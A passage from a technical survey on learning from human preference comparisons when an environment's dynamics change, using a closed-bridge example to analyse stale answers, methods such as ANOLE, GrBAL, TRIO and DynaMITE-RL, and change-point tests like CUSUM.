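Suppose instead that the clips show complete routes. Before the closure, a person sees the agent reach the goal in two steps by the bridge and in four by the road. Both preference models give the bridge clip an 88% chance of being preferred. After the closure, preferring the bridge clip is still right about what the person saw, since that route was shorter, but the agent can no longer take it. If the reward model raises its score for entering the bridge because of this answer, the agent ends up on the detour.

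It is unclear how a person who knows about the closure would now judge the old bridge clip, because the two formulas for regret give different values. They always agree when each action has one possible result and the dynamics stay fixed, but here the dynamics have changed. If regret is the drop from the best expected total to what the agent achieved, the clip's regret is −2, because the best total from F is now −4 and the clip achieved −2. That would make the clip better than the best possible behaviour. If regret is the negated sum of the optimal advantages, the clip's regret is 3, because entering the bridge is now a mistake. The road clip's regret is 0 under both formulas, so the first gives the bridge clip an 88% chance of being preferred and the second gives it 5%.

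In a deterministic task, a clip that the agent can still produce never has negative regret, so a negative value means the clip is now impossible. But some impossible clips have zero or positive regret, so this check won't catch them all.

A related problem arises when an agent learns a simulation of its environment, known as a world model, and shows people imagined behaviour. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of two imagined routes through a maze, one of which takes three steps instead of seven by passing through a wall. A person asked which route is better may choose the impossible one and so reinforce the error. *RENEW* suggests asking which route is more physically realistic, and trains the world model directly on the answers.

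This works in their simulations, but it takes a lot of answers. The basic version needed about a million comparisons to become as accurate as a model trained on 1,000 observed transitions. The improved version, RENEW, concentrates its questions where the world model is uncertain. In ten-by-ten mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%. A program with access to the true dynamics gave all the answers, so the experiments don't show how well people would do.

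Asking whether an old clip of the bridge looks realistic would also help little. The crossing really happened, so it looks realistic and fits common sense about physics. The agent's own record of what now happens at B is much better evidence.

Other old answers remain true but are of little use to the agent. In the delivery robot example, the old preference for a successful climb is still right about which result is better, but it contains no information about how often climbs succeed, which now determines the right choice. Similarly, a person's indifference between the two one-step bridge clips is correct evidence that each step carries the same penalty, but the agent can use it to choose a route only if it also knows where the steps lead.

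### Measuring whether an answer still helps

Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, define the validity of old evidence by its effect on decisions. Their survey covers agents that adapt by reading a record of past experience while their parameters stay fixed. An item in the record is valid if the agent does better with it than without it:

value of item c = expected Q(with c) − expected Q(without c),

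where Q is the action value under the current conditions. A positive value means the item helps, a negative value means it does harm, and a value near zero means it makes no difference.

The definition also applies to the bridge if the 90 old answers count as one item. Suppose the agent would pick a route at random without these answers. It would then need three steps on average before the change and 5.5 after it. With the answers, it always takes the bridge, which needs two steps before the change and seven after. So the answers shortened the average trip by one step before the change and lengthened it by 1.5 steps after.

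However, the definition doesn't work for single answers. Removing one of the 90 doesn't change the agent's choice, so each answer has a value of zero even though together they do harm. Anyone testing old answers this way would have to remove them in groups.

An agent goes wrong if it takes the old answers as evidence about the present, but if it knows they describe the old dynamics, it could still learn from them that the person wants to save steps.

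### Answers that survive the change

Run and Ding stress that age alone doesn't make evidence invalid. Under the regret model, an old answer can remain correct for several reasons.

Comparisons of complete routes are fairly robust to a change of dynamics. When two routes have the same start and deterministic results, regret reduces to partial return, as the 2022 paper by Knox and colleagues showed. Only the rewards along the two routes then matter, so the answer stays correct as long as the agent can still follow both routes step by step. For example, if someone preferred the four-step road to a six-step footpath, closing the bridge doesn't affect that answer.

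Answers about short clips can also stay correct after a change. Suppose roadworks add ten steps to a final stretch that the bridge and the road share. Every option from F becomes ten points worse, so the advantages and the preference stay the same. Answers also stay correct when the best continuations of the choices they compare never involve the affected transitions, provided the change hasn't opened up a better option.

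Sometimes only the strength of a preference changes. If the detour had brought the bridge route to three steps instead of seven, the chance of preferring the bridge would have dropped from 88% to 73%. An agent that trusted the old answers would have been overconfident but would still have picked the right route. At four steps the two routes tie, and from five steps on the old answers favor the wrong route. A change in T alone therefore doesn't show that an answer has reversed. The agent also has to estimate how much the change affects the preference.

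An improvement can also make answers stale. If the bridge reopens, the person's recent answers in favour of the road become wrong and the original ones become right again. An agent that has switched to the road wouldn't notice the reopening, because the road hasn't changed. It would have to revisit the bridge or be told that it had reopened.

Nobody seems to have measured what proportion of a real set of answers stays valid after a typical change, and the proportion surely varies with the task. If 90 of 1,000 stored answers concern the fork and the change doesn't affect the rest, deleting all 1,000 would discard 910 good answers to remove 90 bad ones.

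### How ANOLE learns a task from ten answers

The bridge calculation assumed a large stock of old answers. Ren and colleagues developed ANOLE (Adaptation with Noisy OracLE), a method that identifies a new task from only ten answers. The "oracle" is whoever answers the questions. They based the method on the Rényi-Ulam game, in which one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions, knowing that some answers may be wrong.

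ANOLE first trains on many tasks with known rewards. As in PEARL, it learns a latent task variable z for each task and a policy that depends on z. It also learns a predictor that estimates which of two segments a person would prefer if z described the task. When a new task arrives, ANOLE no longer has access to the rewards.

1. It draws a pool of candidate values of z from those it learned in training.
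2. It picks two stored segments and asks the person which is better.
3. It checks what each candidate would have predicted. If a candidate's prediction differs from the answer, its mismatch count goes up by one.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has used up its questions. It then adopts the candidate with the fewest mismatches and acts on the matching policy.

A simple way to choose questions is to discard every candidate with a mismatch and ask whatever splits the remaining ones in half. This finds the task quickly if all the answers are right, but one wrong answer eliminates the correct candidate. ANOLE instead decides in advance how many errors to tolerate, and measures the remaining uncertainty with Berlekamp's volume, a quantity from a 1968 analysis of communication over noisy channels. For a candidate z it is

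vol(z) = Σ C(K − k, ℓ), summed over ℓ = 0, 1, …, E − m(z).

K is the total number of questions, k is the number asked so far, E is the number of tolerated errors and m(z) is the candidate's mismatch count. C(n, ℓ) is the number of ways to choose ℓ items from n. The volume counts the patterns of future errors that would keep the candidate within its allowance. A candidate with more than E mismatches has no such patterns left, so its volume is zero. (The main definition in the paper leaves the latest answer out of m(z), but the proof in the appendix includes it, as here.)

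With ten questions and two tolerated errors, each candidate starts with a volume of 1 + 10 + 45 = 56. After the first answer, a candidate that predicted it correctly has 1 + 9 + 36 = 46, and one that got it wrong has 1 + 9 = 10. These two volumes always add up to the volume before the answer, here 56, so each question divides the total volume between its two possible answers. ANOLE picks the question whose larger share is as small as possible, so that it makes good progress whichever answer it gets. In practice, it takes the best of 100 randomly drawn pairs.

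The pool has 18 candidates because ten perfect halvings can reduce a total of at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1, and 1,024 / 56 is about 18.3.

### What the tests measured

Ren and colleagues tested ANOLE on six simulated movement tasks, in which a robot had to discover the direction, speed or location that the user wanted. The agent could ask ten questions, and each answer had a 20% chance of being wrong. ANOLE did clearly better than the simple halving strategy and random questions. It also outperformed two versions of PEARL adapted to use preferences. When all the answers were correct, simple halving did just as well, so the advantage came from tolerating errors.

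ANOLE still lost some performance when answers were noisy. This is expected, because it tolerates two errors in ten answers, and a 20% error rate produces more than two about 32% of the time.

The researchers also ran three of the tasks with human answers, collecting 200 per task. The average error rate was 6.2%, and the agent performed better than with the simulated noise. At that rate, if errors are independent, a set of ten answers would contain more than two errors only about 2% of the time. But people saw the desired direction on the screen and the rules never changed, so the 6.2% mainly measures slips in a clear and stable task and doesn't show what share of answers would be misleading after a change.

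One additional test made the first two of the ten answers wrong and the rest right. A change in dynamics after the second question would produce roughly this pattern, although two errors are still within the number ANOLE tolerates.

The ANOLE paper acknowledges that the method can't adapt to changed dynamics, because only the reward differs between its tasks. It proposes adding a component that infers the transition function, and calls for research on how people answer when segments contain unrealistic transitions. Such research would matter in practice because ANOLE takes its questions from stored trajectories and could easily show people something the agent can no longer do.

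### What three stale answers do to ANOLE

Suppose someone extended ANOLE as the paper proposes, so that z described both the goal and the dynamics. Suppose also that the person judges by regret. The following is a derivation, not a result from the paper.

Suppose two candidates have the same goal but different dynamics. In the "open" candidate, the bridge leads straight to the goal, and in the "detour" candidate, it leads onto the detour. While the bridge is open, the agent asks about the fork three times, and the person prefers the bridge each time. Then the bridge closes. The "detour" candidate is now correct, but its three mismatches exceed the allowance of two, so its volume is zero. The "open" candidate has no mismatches and a volume of 1 + 7 + 21 = 29.

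From then on, ANOLE chooses its questions as if the correct candidate didn't exist. It may still ask about the fork, but only if that question divides the other candidates well. If it asks and the person says "road" three times, the "open" candidate drops to zero as well. Once every candidate is at zero, all questions look equally good, so the choice between them is arbitrary.

The agent can still recover, because it chooses the candidate with the fewest mismatches. If four of the seven remaining answers favour the road over the bridge, the "open" candidate has four mismatches and the "detour" candidate still has three. But if the agent had asked about the fork five times before the closure, the five remaining questions could at best produce a tie. If it had asked six times, it would choose "open" even if every later answer were correct.

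Stale answers are so damaging here because they all err in the same direction. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of 20%, the chance that three answers are all wrong is 0.8%. A person who judges by regret has an 88% chance of preferring the open bridge, so the chance that three old answers all contradict the new situation is 68%. Asking more questions helps against random errors because the correct candidate gradually gains more support than the others, but asking more before a change only adds evidence against the candidate that will later be correct.

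Tolerating more errors greatly shrinks the pool of candidates. With ten questions, allowing three errors reduces it from 18 to 5, and allowing four reduces it to 2. It is probably better to drop the assumption that one value of z must explain all the answers. A candidate that stood for "open until the third question, then detour" would have had no mismatches.

ANOLE's standard simulation would not reveal this failure. It generates answers by adding up the rewards in each segment, and these sums stay the same when T changes. Two candidates with the same goal but different dynamics would predict the same answers, so the answers could not change the agent's beliefs about the dynamics. A proper test needs people, or at least simulated answers based on regret under the current dynamics.

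### The nearest existing experiments

Searches of preprints found no experiment that combines a change of dynamics within a task with preference feedback, although such work may have been published elsewhere. Like ANOLE, *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Adaptation from Human Feedback via Preference-Order-Preserving Task Embedding* (Xu and Zhu, 2025) studies adaptation to a new task, but it represents tasks in a new way. The closest work on changes during learning mostly varies what the person wants.

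*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) simulated people whose preferences changed partway through a series of comparisons. It tested random questions against active learning, which uses earlier answers to choose the next question. Active learning worked well when the changes were small, but its lead over random questions shrank as the changes grew. This fits the derivation for ANOLE, in which misleading early answers also distort the choice of later questions.

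*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that an agent needs feedback on its actions if preferences may switch. In the proof, a preference switches once at a random moment, and the agent can detect the switch only through feedback. An agent that ignores feedback then makes mistakes in proportion to the length of the interaction, whereas one that corrects itself after its first error makes only a few per switch. The second result assumes that one correction identifies the right action, but a single noisy comparison is much weaker evidence. An agent facing a change of dynamics, however, can observe the change in its own transitions, an advantage the proof rules out.

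*From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2025) gives the nearest theoretical result. The agent offers a pair of options in each state, learns only which one the person prefers, and moves to a next state that may depend on the pair. A recommendation page is an example, since the items it shows affect what the user looks at next. Preferences may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, but the transition dynamics stay fixed, even in the version where the agent has to learn them.

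Tsuchiya and colleagues compare the agent's losses with those of the best single policy for all the episodes together, and prove how quickly the difference must grow. When the number of episodes T is large, the difference grows roughly in proportion to T^(2/3). It is also H^(1/3) times as large as it would be if the agent's choices didn't affect the next state, where H is the number of steps per episode, so it is twice as large for episodes of eight steps. Because the comparison is with one fixed policy, an agent can do well by this measure without adapting when the dynamics change. If the bridge were open for half the episodes and closed for the other half, always taking the road would take four steps per trip and always taking the bridge would take 4.5 on average. An agent could match the better of these by staying on the road even when the bridge was open.

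*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) comes closest to the problem of changing dynamics. It assumes that people's preferences switch between several modes when other agents behave differently, and it uses comparisons to learn the preferences in each mode and how people switch between them. Each mode has its own reward function, so formally the reward changes. But the behaviour of other agents is also part of the environment's dynamics. If other drivers stop giving way, a person may start to prefer not overtaking because it is now more likely to end in a crash, even though they still want the same safe and quick journey. A model with two reward functions could fit that person's answers as well as a model with one reward function and a change in dynamics.

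## How an agent follows dynamics that change during a task

Every step adds a transition to the agent's record without any work from the person, and a change in the dynamics usually shows up there first. Researchers have found several ways to use this record to keep up with a changing environment, but they designed most of them for agents that receive a numeric reward at every step. An agent that learns from comparisons has no such reward, so it can use some of these methods only in part.

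### Updating a belief about the regime

In the simplest case, the agent knows which regimes are possible but can't see which one is in force. Khetarpal and colleagues point out that the agent then has to form a belief about the regime to act as well as possible. This belief assigns a probability to each regime, and the agent updates it in two stages after each step.

1. It allows for a possible switch by moving a little probability from each regime to those that may follow it.
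2. It multiplies each regime's probability by how likely that regime made the observed transition, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Ren, Sootla and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution*, write this as

b_new(i) ∝ T_i(s' | s, a) × Σ ρ(j → i) b_old(j),

where the sum runs over all regimes j. (They are a different group from the one behind ANOLE.) T_i is the transition dynamics in regime i, and ρ(j → i) is the probability that regime j gives way to regime i in one step. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The formula uses states and actions but no rewards.

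Suppose the agent at the fork has a camera that reports once per step whether the bridge is open or blocked, and the report is right 95% of the time. At each step there is a 2% chance that the bridge becomes blocked, after which it stays blocked. Just before the first report, the agent puts the probability of "blocked" at 2%. The camera then reports "blocked", and the belief becomes

(0.02 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.28.

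One "blocked" report raises the agent's belief that the bridge is blocked to only 0.28, because the bridge is so much more likely to be open that most "blocked" reports are false. Before the second report, the agent allows for another possible switch, which raises the belief to 0.28 + 0.72 × 0.02 ≈ 0.29. A second "blocked" report then raises it to 0.89, while an "open" report lowers it to 0.02.

At each point, the agent should take the route that is shorter on average. If the agent assigns probability b to the bridge being blocked, the bridge route takes 2 + 5b steps on average and the road takes 4, so the road is better once b exceeds 0.4. The agent therefore keeps using the bridge after one alarm and switches to the road after two.

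### What the switching step does

Without the first stage of the update, the agent would treat the regime as fixed and give old reports as much weight as new ones. Each "open" report would divide the odds of "blocked" by 19, and each "blocked" report would multiply them by 19. After ten "open" reports, the agent would need twelve "blocked" reports before it took the road. The stored preference answers cause the same problem.

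With the switching step, the belief in "blocked" never falls below 2% before a report, however many times the camera has reported "open", so two alarms in a row are always enough to make the agent react. The assumed switching probability determines how quickly the agent discounts old reports. If the agent assumed 10% per step, a single alarm would raise its belief to about 68% and it would react at once, but it would also react to every false alarm, and 5% of reports from an open bridge are false. With 2%, it takes two false alarms to mislead the agent, either in a row or with a single "open" report between them. If errors are independent, the chance that any two given reports from an open bridge are both false is 0.25%.

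The belief also changes when the agent sees nothing useful. Transitions on the road are equally likely whether the bridge is open or blocked, so the second stage doesn't change the belief, but the first keeps raising it. Without a camera, an agent that started at 2% would pass the 40% mark after about 25 steps away from the bridge. It would then avoid a bridge that may well be open because it hadn't checked for a while.

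Now suppose a blocked bridge also has a 2% chance per step of reopening. As the agent travels by road, its belief in "blocked" drifts down towards 50% but never reaches 40%, so an agent that only compared expected trip lengths would never try the bridge again. Ren, Sootla and colleagues prove that the best policy chooses actions from the state and the belief together, using a value function Q(s, b, a) that takes into account how the belief will change. The agent can then include the benefit to later trips when it decides whether to check the bridge. At a belief of 50%, a trial crossing takes 4.5 steps on average, half a step more than the road, but if the bridge turns out to be open, the agent saves two steps on every trip until the next closure.

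### Finding out which regimes exist

The calculation required the regimes and their probabilities to be known in advance. Ren, Sootla and colleagues learn them from recorded states and actions, given only an upper limit on the number of regimes. They start from a statistical assumption, the sticky hierarchical Dirichlet process, that favours explanations with few regimes and few switches. This suits the equipment failures they consider. They distinguish soft failures, in which an action loses part of its effect, from hard failures, in which it has no effect. One soft failure can overload other parts and start a chain of failures.

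The learned model may still contain regimes that hardly ever occur. To remove them, the researchers calculate each regime's long-run share of time and delete those below a threshold. They then adjust the remaining probabilities so that a path through a deleted regime becomes a direct switch from the regime before it to the regime after it.

This works for regimes that recur but needs care with one-way changes. If a blocked bridge never reopens, the long-run share of "open" is zero, so the rule would delete the regime in which the agent started. It could also delete the regime for a rare but serious emergency.

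Ren, Sootla and colleagues tested the method in simulations of a pole on a cart, a drone taking off and a car turning left at a junction. They report that it recovered the true number of regimes and succeeded where leading methods for continual learning and for hidden states failed. The regimes changed during an episode, so the method covers within-task change.

### Adjusting a model to the last few transitions

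A list of regimes is less useful when nobody has seen the failure before. Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, keep a single model of the dynamics and adjust it at every step. Their main method, GrBAL (gradient-based adaptive learner), uses a neural network with parameters θ to predict the next state from the current state and action. It computes adjusted parameters

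θ' = θ + ψ ∇ [ (1/M) Σ log p_θ(s_next | s, a) ],

where the sum runs over the last M transitions and ψ sets the size of the adjustment. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the bracketed quantity fastest. The update therefore makes the latest transitions more probable under the model. The agent plans a few steps ahead with θ', takes the first action of the plan, goes back to the original θ and starts again with the newest M transitions.

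An ordinary network would need far more data to change its predictions usefully. GrBAL trains the model to adapt quickly by repeatedly adjusting it to M transitions, testing it on the next K and altering θ and ψ to improve the result. This assumes that the dynamics stay the same for M + K steps. Nagabandi and colleagues argue that this assumption rarely fails because adaptation takes less than a second, and that the agent doesn't need to know when a change happens.

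In some of the tests, the dynamics changed partway through a run. A simulated two-legged runner lost the use of one joint and then another, and a simulated four-legged robot lost the use of a leg. GrBAL did better than the other methods when all of them had the equivalent of 1.5 to 3 hours of experience. In the leg test and a test where the runner crossed floating blocks, it even beat a model trained on unlimited data from the test environment.

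The preparation matters, as one comparison shows. The researchers took a standard model that had not been trained to adapt and adjusted it during the test with the same kind of gradient step. Where the environment changed quickly, the adjusted model did worse than the same model without adjustment. An agent that adapts too slowly can fit conditions that have already passed.

They also tried GrBAL on a small six-legged robot, trained on about 30 minutes of random movement on each of three surfaces. The robot coped with a missing leg, a slope, faulty position readings and a load to pull, none of which had appeared in training. On the familiar surfaces, adapting made little consistent difference. On artificial turf, for example, GrBAL's error score was lower than the standard model's on a zigzag path (2.79 against 3.52) but higher on a figure of eight (3.40 against 2.61).

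These tests suit GrBAL because a missing leg affects every step the robot takes, so any few recent transitions contain evidence of it. The closed bridge affects the transition at only one place. If an agent runs onto the detour once and then uses the road for M steps, its latest M transitions no longer include the closure. If θ came from training with an open bridge, the agent will plan to cross it again. A belief about regimes can retain the evidence for much longer because it carries over from one step to the next.

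### Predicting the next task from a trend

Forgetting quickly also wastes information when changes follow a pattern. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning by Tracking Task Non-stationarity* (Poiani, Tirinzoni and Restelli, 2021) introduces TRIO, which tries to predict the next task before the agent meets it. Each task has a latent variable ω, such as the friction of the ground, that stays fixed within an episode but may change between episodes.

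During training, the designers know the true ω of each task. They train an inference network to estimate it from a trajectory, starting from a prior, which is a guess with a stated uncertainty. For each trajectory the network tries to minimise

‖μ − ω‖² + tr(Σ) + (λ/H) KL(q ‖ prior).

The first term is the squared error of the estimate μ, and the second is the total uncertainty that the network outputs. The third penalizes moving away from the prior. This penalty shrinks as the number of steps H increases, so a bad prior is easier to correct when the trajectory is long. Training covers many priors, some vague and some precise, so that the policy learns to act under different degrees of uncertainty.

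In use, TRIO no longer has access to the true ω. After each episode, it records its estimate of ω, fits a curve to all the estimates so far and extends the curve by one episode to predict the next value. The curve-fitting method, a Gaussian process, also estimates how uncertain the prediction is. TRIO uses the prediction as its prior for the next episode.

The test of changing dynamics was a minigolf game in which friction varied with the weather or the state of the course. The agent lost one point for each stroke that fell short and 100 for hitting the ball past the hole. When friction rose and fell smoothly, the main version of TRIO did as well as a version that knew the true distribution in advance. VariBAD, a method that starts from scratch in each task, began with gentle strokes to test the ground, which was sensible when friction was low but wasted strokes when it was high.

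In the second sequence, friction rose as the course deteriorated and dropped suddenly whenever workers repaired it. TRIO tracked the rise well, but after a repair it still predicted high friction, so it hit the ball too hard and overshot the hole. When dynamics change suddenly, a prediction based on a trend can therefore be worse than no prediction.

TRIO would suit the delivery robot if its motor wore out a little from one shift to the next, but it isn't designed for a motor that fails during an episode. It also takes rewards as input, along with states and actions. In the other tests by Poiani and colleagues, the change was to the goal, which was a target speed or a location.

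### Switches at unknown times within an episode

*DynaMITE-RL* (Liang, Tennenholtz et al., 2024) lets the latent task variable change during an episode at moments the agent isn't told about. It builds on VariBAD, which trains its inference network to reconstruct a whole episode from the network's current estimate of the latent variable. That makes sense if the variable never changes, but if it does, the network has to use an estimate of the variable's current value to reconstruct transitions that came from a different one.

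DynaMITE-RL therefore makes three changes. It predicts when each regime ends and reconstructs only the transitions from the current one. It starts each new regime with its last belief about the previous one, so it can learn which regimes tend to follow which. It also adds a training penalty when the belief moves away from its value at the end of the regime, since more evidence about something fixed should generally bring the belief closer to that final value.

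In six simulated tests, DynaMITE-RL scored higher than five other methods. In one of them, a running robot had to match a changing target speed against the wind. DynaMITE-RL scored −42.8, compared with −188.5 for VariBAD and −155.3 for SecBAD, Chen and colleagues' method for regimes that last a while and then jump. Using the previous belief mattered most. Without it, DynaMITE-RL was only slightly better than VariBAD. The full method's advantage over VariBAD disappeared when the target speed changed at every step, as one would expect, because a regime that lasts one step provides no evidence that the agent can use in the next.

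These results are strong evidence about changing goals but weaker evidence about changing dynamics. Only the wind test changed the dynamics, and it also changed the target speed. In the simplest test, the reward alternated between two cells on a grid. Movement worked the same way throughout, so the agent could learn which cell to visit only from the reward.

The formal model also draws a new state at each switch, so it doesn't quite describe an agent that is standing on the bridge when the far end closes.

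### Agents that adapt by reading their own history

PEARL, GrBAL, TRIO and DynaMITE-RL date from 2018 to 2024. Run and Ding survey more recent work, called in-context reinforcement learning, in which the agent reads a record called its context. This may include transitions, rewards, demonstrations, retrieved memories and notes. They cover DICP (2025), which infers the dynamics from its context and uses them to plan, and a 2026 method that combines evidence in the context with prior estimates of value, so that the agent can decide how far to trust that evidence. NS-Gym (2025) provides test environments in which the MDP changes.

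Such an agent can in principle react to a change within an episode, because each new transition enters the context immediately. Whether it does depends largely on its training. If every training history comes from a stable task, the network learns to treat old evidence as reliable. Run and Ding therefore suggest checking whether the training data contain examples in which useful context becomes wrong and the agent gains by changing its behaviour. Old and new evidence should sometimes appear in the same context, so that the network can learn to resolve conflicts between them.

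A longer context doesn't solve this, because it also holds more outdated material. Retrieving only the most relevant memories doesn't solve it either, unless the system has a good test of relevance. The fork looks the same after the bridge closes, so a search for similar situations would return old crossings. A search for the best results would also return them, because those two-step trips are the fastest on record. A search for recent trips would avoid the mistake, but the agent would then ignore useful memories when the bridge reopened.

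Summaries are risky for a different reason. A language model might keep the note "take the bridge, it is the fastest way" and discard the records of the trips behind it. After the bridge closes, the note still looks reliable, and it doesn't include when or under what conditions it was true. Run and Ding warn that such advice can remain after the rules, tools or preferences that made it correct have changed. They also cite studies in which language models with fixed parameters needed explicit summaries or algorithmic help to explore reliably, so having the right information in the context may not be enough.

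Many existing tests avoid the hardest case, in which the agent must choose between old and new evidence. The agent never faces this choice if the task changes only between episodes, or if the experimenter clears the context at the change. Run and Ding argue that tests should keep both kinds of evidence available to the agent, and should include at least one case where it should discard old evidence and another where it should start using old evidence again.

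### Measuring recovery

Run and Ding propose several measures of how well an agent copes when parts of its context stop improving its decisions. Average reward alone isn't enough, because an agent that scores well before a change and badly after it can still have a respectable average.

Dynamic regret compares the agent with the best policy for the conditions at each moment:

dynamic regret = Σ [V*_t(s_t) − V_agent(s_t)].

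Here V*_t is the best achievable value under the dynamics in force at time t. In the bridge example, an agent that keeps using the closed bridge adds 3 to its dynamic regret with each whole trip. If it relied on the 90 old answers and received one new answer per trip, it would need about 76 trips to switch to the road, wasting roughly 228 steps. An agent that always took the road would add 2 per trip while the bridge was open. Comparing it with the best single policy may not reveal this loss.

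Recovery time is the number of steps or trips after a change before the agent's performance recovers. Performance is averaged over a short window, and the agent has recovered at the start of the first window whose average reaches a chosen share of the best possible. Suppose each trip scores 10 points minus its length, so a trip by the road scores 6 and a trip by the bridge, with its detour, scores 3. After the change, the agent makes two more trips by the bridge and then switches to the road. With a window of three trips and a target of 90%, it needs an average of 5.4. The windows starting at the first, second and third trips average 4, 5 and 6, so the recovery time is two trips.

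The ten points in that example make the target reachable. If the score were just minus the number of steps, the best possible result would be −4 and the target would be 90% of that, or −3.6, which even a perfect agent could not reach. Anyone who uses this measure on a task with negative rewards has to shift the scale first or define the target as a maximum shortfall from the best possible result.

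Sensitivity to stale context is how much performance drops when outdated items are added to valid context. The measure can also be applied to stored answers. With only the ten answers from after the closure, the agent takes the road and needs four steps. With the 90 old answers added, it takes the bridge and needs seven, so the sensitivity is three steps. Because the measure adds all the stale answers at once, it detects harm that testing them one at a time would miss.

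An agent could do well on all three measures by forgetting everything old, as long as earlier regimes never returned. Run and Ding therefore recommend also measuring how long the agent takes to recover when one does.

### What transitions cannot reveal

The methods need different information while they adapt, which matters a great deal for an agent that has only comparisons.

| Method | Can the change come during an episode? | Information used to adapt | Where the goal comes from |
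|---|---|---|---|
| Belief about regimes, Ren, Sootla and colleagues | Yes | States and actions | A numeric reward, used to work out the policy |
| GrBAL, Nagabandi and colleagues | Yes | States and actions | A reward function, given to the planner |
| TRIO, Poiani and colleagues | No | States, actions and rewards | Numeric rewards |
| DynaMITE-RL, Liang and colleagues | Yes | States, actions and rewards | Numeric rewards |
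| In-context agents, Run and Ding | Yes, if the context spans the change | The context, which usually includes rewards | Rewards, feedback or instructions |

The belief update and GrBAL can follow new dynamics without observing rewards, so an agent that learns from comparisons could use either one. But the agent still needs a reward function to choose its actions, and transitions can't supply one. The probability of a transition depends on T and the action, not on what the person wants. If the agent's beliefs about the dynamics and the goal start out independent, observing more transitions doesn't change its belief about the goal.

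For example, one person might dislike every step equally, while another dislikes a step on the road twice as much as any other. When the bridge is open, the bridge route has a penalty of two points for both people, while the road has a penalty of four for the first person and eight for the second. Both therefore prefer the bridge and will nearly always say so when the agent asks. After the closure, the penalty for the bridge route rises to seven, so the first person should switch to the road, but the second should still take the bridge route. An agent could know the new dynamics perfectly and still not know which route to choose. It would need either a new answer or an old one about some other choice on which the two people would differ.

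A reward model of the usual kind calculates its scores from states and actions that the agent has already seen, so using those scores in place of true rewards in TRIO or DynaMITE-RL would give the agent no further evidence about the regime or the person. The scores could also do harm, because scores learned from judgements of regret can keep favouring the bridge even when the agent knows it is closed.

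## Testing old answers and choosing new questions

An agent can accurately track a change in the dynamics without identifying which of its stored answers are out of date. Some may be out of date if the agent's predictions of what happens next begin to fail, or if the person's new answers begin to contradict the reward model. Detecting failed predictions takes no human time, but they don't show which preferences depend on the transition that changed. Contradictory answers are direct evidence about preferences, but each one takes a few seconds of someone's attention and may be a mistake.

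### When predictions fail

The delivery robot fails one in ten attempts at the ramp when its motor is healthy and eight in ten when the motor is weak. A failed attempt is therefore eight times as likely with a weak motor, and a successful one is 4.5 times as likely with a healthy motor. These figures are called likelihood ratios, and the agent can multiply them if the attempts are independent. Three failures in a row multiply the odds of a weak motor by 512. At the bridge, a single crossing that ends on the detour is enough to show that the dynamics have changed, because the old dynamics made that outcome impossible.

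The agent's prediction errors show where the dynamics changed, but not which old answers to distrust. Roadworks on a stretch that both routes share would make its predictions just as wrong without changing which route people prefer at the fork.

Predictions can also fail when the dynamics haven't changed. An agent that is still improving reaches unfamiliar states, where its model will be less accurate. It can avoid most of these false alarms by counting only errors on actions it has often tried in the same state. But it can't detect changes in states it never visits.

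### Asking an old question again

A new answer may contradict the reward model because the dynamics have changed, the person wants something else, the person made a mistake, or the reward model generalises badly to clips it hasn't seen. Repeating an old question largely rules out the last explanation, since the agent has already fitted the reward model to those two clips.

The repeated question must be one whose answer the change would reverse. At the fork, the answer reverses only if the person judges by regret and knows about the closure, so showing them a recent trip along the detour before asking would help.

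CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a test from industrial quality control that dates from the 1950s. Applied to repeated questions, it keeps a running score S and updates it after each answer:

S_new = max(0, S_old + log(P_after / P_before)).

P_before is the probability of the answer if nothing has changed, and P_after is its probability after the suspected change. The score S never drops below zero, so a hundred confirming answers from last week can't delay an alarm today. The alarm goes off when S passes a chosen threshold. A threshold of log 100, about 4.6, corresponds to odds of 100 to 1.

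The following figures for the bridge are derived, not taken from an experiment. Suppose the agent already knows from many earlier answers that the person preferred the bridge 88% of the time. A person who judges by regret prefers the road 12% of the time before the closure and 95% of the time after it. Each "road" answer therefore multiplies the odds of a change by 8, which adds 2.08 to the score, and each "bridge" answer divides the odds by 18.6, which subtracts 2.92.

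| "Road" answers in a row | Likelihood odds of a change | Score | Probability of a change, starting from 2% | Probability of a change, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 to 1 | 2.08 | 14% | 89% |
| 2 | 64 to 1 | 4.16 | 57% | 98% |
| 3 | 510 to 1 | 6.23 | 91% | 99.8% |

It takes three reversed answers in a row to set off the alarm. If the person says "road" twice and then "bridge", the score falls to 1.24, and it takes two more "road" answers to pass the threshold. On average, the alarm goes off 3.3 questions after a closure, which takes about 10 to 16 seconds of the person's time. If new answers were simply added to the 90 old ones, it would take about 76 questions to change the agent's choice.

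The probability of a change depends partly on how likely a change was to begin with, so likelihood odds of 100 to 1 don't make it 99% certain. If the agent starts at 2%, two reversed answers raise the probability to 57%, and a third raises it to 91%. The road becomes the better route at 40%, so the agent should switch to it after the second answer. But it has good reason to wait for the third before deleting anything from its database, since a wasted trip is a much smaller loss than 90 good answers.

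The last column shows why the two warnings work well together. If the agent has just had an unexpected transition and thinks there is a 50% chance of a change that matters at the fork, one "road" answer raises that probability to 89% and one "bridge" answer lowers it to 5%. The agent can use its prediction errors to decide when and where to ask, and then needs only one or two questions.

### When the new preference is unknown

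CUSUM requires the agent to specify P_after, but an agent that doesn't understand a change can't know how strongly the person will now prefer the road. Bayesian online change-point detection avoids this requirement by keeping a probability for each possible length of time since the last change. The agent updates these probabilities as it would a belief over regimes, but it doesn't need a list of regimes. It first moves a little probability from every length to "a change has just happened", then multiplies each length's probability by the probability of the newest answer given the earlier answers since the supposed change.

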